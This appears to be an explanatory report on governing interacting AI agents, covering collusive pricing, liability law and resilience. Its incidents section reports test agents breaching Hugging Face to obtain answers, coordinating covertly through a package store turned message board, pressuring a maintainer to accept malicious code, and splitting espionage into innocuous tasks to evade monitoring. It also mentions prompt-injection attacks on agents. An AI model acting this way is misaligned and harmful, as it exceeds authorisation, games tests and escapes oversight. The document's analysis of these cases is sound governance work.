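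Reducing the tick size helps only up to a point. Cartea and colleagues found that a smaller tick made offers more likely to exceed the competitive level, though by a smaller amount, and that the programs took longer to settle. Q-learning, a common learning method, often ended up above even the highest price at which the sellers should have got stuck. Dyhrberg, Foley and Svec (2022), in *When Bigger is Better*, add that very small ticks encourage traders to undercut each other by trivial amounts, which harms market quality.

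The cap also depends on sellers considering one round at a time. Suppose instead that three sellers charge 5 above cost and that, if one undercuts, the others drop to cost permanently. With a tick of 1, collusion lasts if each seller values the next round's profit at 58% or more of this round's. With a tick of 0.01, the threshold is 67%. A smaller tick makes this kind of collusion only slightly harder to sustain, so it would probably have had little effect on the agents in Anthropic's pricing game.

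### Where restrictions could be enforced

Hammond and colleagues doubt that all of this is feasible. Developers, data and users are spread across many countries, and developers can't easily govern or curtail open-weight models after release, because someone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it.

This objection is stronger against rules about training, which are hard to apply to a model already on thousands of private computers. An exchange can still halt trading whichever models placed the orders, and the mill can refuse to deal with any agent that has no ID. Measures enforced where agents deal with others should therefore remain most effective as open-weight models improve, which OpenAI expects to happen soon.

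### Three incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had turned a shared store of software packages into a message board.

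OpenAI wasn't running its usual monitoring. Anderson writes that the company intentionally disabled it, but OpenAI says only that its chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works, "did not run" on these evaluations. OpenAI did deliberately leave off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the models' full abilities. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had by then studied this behaviour, but monitoring is still the measure most likely to have prevented the attack.

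Better incident reporting might have helped even earlier. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity in late May. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to the test and the message board but advised that the run needn't stop. When the package store failed a week later, the leaders handling the response didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI rebuilt the store, told its maker about the security flaw and resumed testing. Software companies customarily report flaws in code to one another, but they had no such custom for reporting what agents do.

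Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. That was on 20 July, a week after the main intrusion. Traceable IDs could have shortened the delay, but only if the agents had used them instead of real users' leaked credentials. Inside OpenAI, many test runs shared one login to the package store, which made it harder to tell agents apart. OpenAI withdrew that login in early July, and the agents soon rebuilt their message board through a route that required no login.

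Requiring proof of authority might have stopped some of the agents. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission. Other agents recognised that the activity was wrong and left. If they had had a way to alert a person, they might also have reported it.

OpenAI has since adopted something close to a circuit breaker. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the run continued unless someone decided to stop it. A pause could not have undone all the damage, because agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset.

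The second incident also happened during a cybersecurity test. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute announced on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into real software by pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project. Copies of the model also used accounts that other copies had created on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

Agent IDs would have shown that agents were behind these accounts if every account had carried one. But an agent that poses as a person won't volunteer an ID, and a website can't treat a missing ID as suspicious unless human users prove that they are human. Requiring that proof would seriously reduce users' privacy, a problem Hammond and colleagues don't address when they discuss IDs. Having a human approve any contact with outsiders would have been less burdensome and probably more effective. Telling the model that its target was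 real might not have been enough, since some of the OpenAI agents recognised that they were attacking an outside company, probably without authorisation, and carried on.

In the third incident, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people intended the harm. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Claude divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other Claude agents. Human control offered no protection because the attackers had that control. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect that the tasks were parts of an attack. Monitoring that linked all the agents working for one customer would have been more likely to detect the attack, and Anthropic could build that alone as long as every agent was Claude. If the group had spread the work over several companies' models, those companies would have had to share what they saw, and none of them could have seen any part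 the group ran on a downloaded model.

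## Who answers for harm caused by several agents, and who is able to prevent it?

Liability law determines who bears the loss when monitoring and restrictions fail. It can also prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid it. Hammond and colleagues see two difficulties in applying liability law to groups of agents. Nobody may be liable for what an individual agent did, and when several parties are liable, it may be unclear how to divide the loss among them.

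### Harm without fault

Legal liability often depends on fault, meaning that someone owed the victim a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care. If an agent does something that neither its developer nor its user intended or should have expected, both may escape liability. Courts have also decided few cases on what people should expect agents to do.

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders coffee with the quantity "18" and the date "03-07-2026". The order is for 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Each agent follows its own firm's conventions, so it's hard to say which firm was careless.

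This gap should narrow as evidence accumulates, though the victims of early cases may get no compensation. After a few well-publicised cases, a firm could hardly claim that a mix-up over dates was unforeseeable. Joint tests and incident reports also affect liability, because they change what a court can expect firms to know.

### Dividing the loss

Suppose the order is for medicine, and a clinic, a pharmacy and a courier each use agents from a different firm. A miscommunication between the agents leaves a patient without treatment, and the resulting injury costs the patient $1 million. A court finds the clinic's supplier 50% responsible, the pharmacy's supplier 30% and the courier's supplier 20%, but the clinic's supplier is insolvent.

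Under proportionate liability, each firm owes only its own share. The patient recovers $300,000 from one solvent firm and $200,000 from the other, and bears the remaining $500,000 of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the patient can recover the full $1 million from either solvent firm. That firm can then ask the others for their shares, but the insolvent one cannot pay.

If the patient sues the courier's supplier, that firm pays $1 million and gets $300,000 back from the pharmacy's supplier. It can reasonably complain that it bears $700,000 of a loss for which it was 20% responsible. The law could reduce that burden by splitting the insolvent firm's half between the other two in proportion to their shares of responsibility. The pharmacy's supplier would then bear $600,000 and the courier's supplier $400,000, which is still twice what each was responsible for.

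On the other hand, somebody has to bear the missing $500,000, and the patient did nothing wrong. The suppliers can also protect themselves, for example by dealing only with insured firms. That is realistic for firms that work together regularly, but less so for an agent that meets a stranger's agent for a few seconds. Large firms might also respond by refusing to deal with small ones.

Hammond and colleagues think joint and several liability could help allocate responsibility, but only once the law has settled who answers for each agent. The rule only determines how much a firm already found liable may have to pay. If all three suppliers took reasonable care, the patient recovers nothing from them under either rule.

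### What EU law covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), removes the need to prove fault for some of these harms. It applies to products that enter the market or come into use after 8 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December that year. Agents released earlier remain under the 1985 directive.

Software counts as a product. The preamble adds that developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers, according to *EU*, a notice from the legal research service DataGuidance. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires.

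One provision is well suited to agents because it requires courts, when judging whether a product is defective, to consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to use with it, including products connected to it. The patient could therefore argue that the pharmacy's agent was defective because it couldn't handle another agent's date format, even if it worked perfectly by itself.

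The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which could be hard when three firms hold the records. Under the directive, once the patient has made a plausible case, a court can order a firm to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the firm doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the firm then has to disprove it.

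Under the directive, firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the patient could claim the whole $1 million from either solvent supplier. If every liable firm were insolvent, the patient would depend on a national compensation scheme, which is optional for member states.

However, a manufacturer can escape liability for unforeseeable harm if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This is harder to prove than reasonable care, because the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what the firm knew. The defence could still protect the maker of an agent that fails in a new kind of interaction. Member states can remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they show that this serves the public interest.

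The directive's narrow coverage is a bigger limitation. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used purely for work, or loss of private data. A bakery whose agent orders too much flour can't use the directive, nor can a driver who overpays for petrol or a company such as Hugging Face after a break-in. They have to rely on contracts, competition law or national rules about fault. The directive is therefore weakest for conflict and collusion, where losses are usually financial.

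The directive also doesn't cover some developers and users of agents. A clinic that only uses an agent isn't liable under it, though it could be if it had built or substantially modified the agent. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity.

The EU AI Act instead sets duties that apply before any harm occurs. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents have no category of their own but fall under the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models, including bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. A model's ability to act autonomously or use tools can count towards classifying it as a systemic risk. If it is classified that way, its developer must assess and manage the risks of its use in agents.

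Most of the Act's rules began to apply on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026). One of them requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI. But AAIF, an industry group for AI agents, notes that the rule doesn't cover an agent that talks only to other machines, so the bakery's agent wouldn't have to identify itself to the mill's.

The strictest duties, which cover "high-risk" systems, have not started. The main high-risk areas include critical infrastructure, employment, essential services and law enforcement, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Duties in these areas were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August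 2028.

The delay probably affects compensation as well. Under the liability directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Claimants can't use a breach of the high-risk duties to get this presumption until those duties apply.

The European Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security. In its answer, the Commission doesn't discuss what two firms' agents might do together when each complies with the Act.

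### Could a group of agents be responsible?

When no single agent or firm seems to be at fault, people may want to hold the group responsible. The law already does something similar with companies. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, an official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no court held anyone responsible in proportion to the harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Corporate liability can fill it by making the company pay even when no employee is personally liable.

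The philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the idea of group agency, applies it to AI in an interview published by Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*. Matija Franklin, who asked the questions, is also a co-author of the 2025 report. For List, a group is an agent in its own right only if it has:

- a representation of its environment
- goals
- the capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals

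A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square doesn't, even if it behaves in ways none of its members planned.

Most of the failures in Anthropic's experiments look more like the crowd. The agents that flooded a job queue had similar ideas but no common plan. The OpenAI agents came closer to acting as a group, since they shared findings on a message board and used them to coordinate. But it's debatable whether the group had a goal of its own or each agent just found the others useful.

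Even a true group agent would be hard to punish. A court can take a company's assets, but a group of AI agents normally has none, and List leaves open what the equivalent sanction would be. Franklin mentions that Argentina's government has considered giving legal status to companies run by AI. Such a company could own assets, but its founders could leave it with almost none, and the injured patient would then face one more insolvent defendant. Compulsory insurance would help the patient more than legal status alone.

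List has proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system can itself bear responsibility or legal representatives accept full responsibility for it. To bear responsibility, a system must be able to judge right from wrong and have the information and control to act on its judgement. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring moral AI would be too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. Da Silva adds that transferring responsibility to representatives works only by applying norms of group responsibility that are already independently justified, so AI needs no special norms.

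Da Silva's objection seems right for most present cases. If one company runs all the agents, it is the obvious representative. If the agents belong to three companies, none of them can easily answer for the whole group, and holding all three jointly and severally liable is more practical than treating their agents as a new legal person.

### How far one organisation's control reaches

Liability can prevent harm only if the firms that pay could have done something about it. Reid and colleagues examine this in their August 2026 study for Australia's government. They sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents have in common, judged by the pair of interacting agents that shares the least.

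| Tier | Example | Who can stop the agents | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | An insurer's own agents process claims | The insurer can stop them all | The insurer |
| Federated governance | Retailers' agents set prices in one online marketplace | Each retailer can stop its own, and the marketplace can suspend any | Each retailer holds a part, unless the marketplace requires a shared log |
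| Open environments | A shop's agent serves customers' agents that it can't identify | The shop can stop only its own | Each side, and one side may be anonymous |

The insurer can undo most of its agents' mistakes itself. But once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organisation, undoing it requires that organisation's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court, all of which work at human speed. A marketplace can prepare for this by writing cancellation periods into its terms and settling in advance how participants will share a loss. Under the EU directive, however, no such contract can reduce what an injured person may claim from a manufacturer.

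In the open tier, even noticing a problem is hard. Reid and colleagues cite an analysis of Moltbook, a social network for agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents reading the posts. If such an attack spread from agent to agent, each organisation might see only one strange message or an unexpected request to a server. Agent IDs would help trace responsibility, but nobody can force every agent on the open internet to carry one.

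An organisation can also change tiers without meaning to. The insurer may think it governs the whole system, until a customer starts using an agent to file claims. An attacker can also cause such a change. Security researchers at Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent built with OpenClaw, free software for building personal agents, open a new chat channel and respond to an attacker's messages there. A company that classifies its system only at launch could therefore rely on controls that no longer cover every agent involved.

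Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk and where nobody can, but they make no policy recommendations. Hammond and colleagues assign tasks to governments, AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, but they don't say where a company's own control ends, so the two studies are more useful together. An insurer can stop its own agents without a new public body. A marketplace can write and enforce its own rules, though it may need outside pressure if it earns more when prices are high. The case for government action is strongest in the open tier, where no operator exists.

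National governments also have the least control here, because a shop's agent may be dealing with an agent built in one country and run from another. Hammond and colleagues therefore call for coordinated international oversight, though they concede that it has traditionally been slow for AI. Reid and colleagues cite aviation as a case where shared rules work. A flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine even though it involves two national regulators, because both follow a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. The comparison is limited, however, because a country can refuse to let an aircraft land, while an agent can do business there without passing any checkpoint.

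While they wait, countries can make someone within their borders liable when a manufacturer is abroad. For manufacturers outside the EU, for example, the liability directive also makes the importer or authorised representative in the EU liable, so an injured person can sue someone there. This will work less well for software that people download directly from abroad.

### Preparing society for agents

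Some harms will occur despite both liability and control. To keep failures gradual, Hammond and colleagues recommend looking in advance for processes that work only because people are limited in number and ability. In their example, an AI assistant disrupts restaurant reservations simply by booking every restaurant in town.

Suppose a town has 40 restaurants with 30 tables each. If 30 people have assistants of this kind, the assistants can reserve all 1,200 tables for an evening when their users need only 30. Each booking is legal, and nobody loses enough to sue. No assistant is defective, since each does what its user wants.

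A small change to booking would fix most of this. If every booking required a $5 deposit, refunded on arrival, an ordinary diner would pay nothing extra, while someone who booked all 40 restaurants and showed up at one would lose $195. Restaurants could also release any table the guest hadn't confirmed by the afternoon, so that a rush of bookings caused some inconvenience instead of an empty dining room. Neither measure depends on who built the assistant or whether it has an ID.

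Complaints procedures, public consultations and job applications all depend on writing taking effort. It is harder to find such processes before agents overwhelm them. Deposits would be a worse remedy here, because they would deter poor people as well as hoarders.

Unequal access to agents is also a concern, because more capable or more numerous agents could out-negotiate or exploit the agents of people who can afford less. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that access to AI was not much more unequal than access to other online services, but they expected this to change if users could get better results by paying for more computing at the time of use. They suggested that governments subsidise access.

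Subsidies could make the restaurant problem worse, because more people would have assistants that hoard tables. Nor would they equalise bargaining power if richer users could still buy more computing power. It would make sense to repair the processes first, so that an extra agent brings less advantage, and to direct subsidies to uses where having a weak agent harms people most, such as disputes with a landlord or an insurer. But if most people had an agent, governments could also use agents to consult citizens more often and in more detail, as Hammond and colleagues propose.

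In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would put resilience at the centre of AI policy. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and treat alignment as only one defence among several. A main reason is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society can't count on every developer and user to be careful.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, offers an explanation for the neglect. AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm through tests, release conditions and limits on use, and do little to prepare a joint response for when prevention fails. As with the ten firms' safeguards, whoever pays for that preparation shares the benefit with everyone else. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organisations commit to a response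 in advance and have shared procedures and permanent places to coordinate.

The opposing view is that harm must be prevented at the source. Kapoor and colleagues attribute a version of it to some of the AI industry's strongest critics, who see slowing progress in AI capabilities as the main protection. The argument is strongest for harms that can't be reversed or that happen too fast to respond to. For example, a hospital can switch to paper records when its software fails, but it can't make stolen medical records secret again. One fix by a developer can also protect millions of users, while resilience requires restaurants, clinics and courts to each make their own changes.

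The two approaches compete for money and attention, but they cover different failures. In the medicine example, a common date format would have prevented the misunderstanding, but every supplier would have had to adopt it. A pharmacist who phoned patients about uncollected prescriptions might have caught the mistake before the patient was harmed, whichever agent had made it. A pharmacy that replaces that pharmacist with another agent running on the same model may lose this protection.
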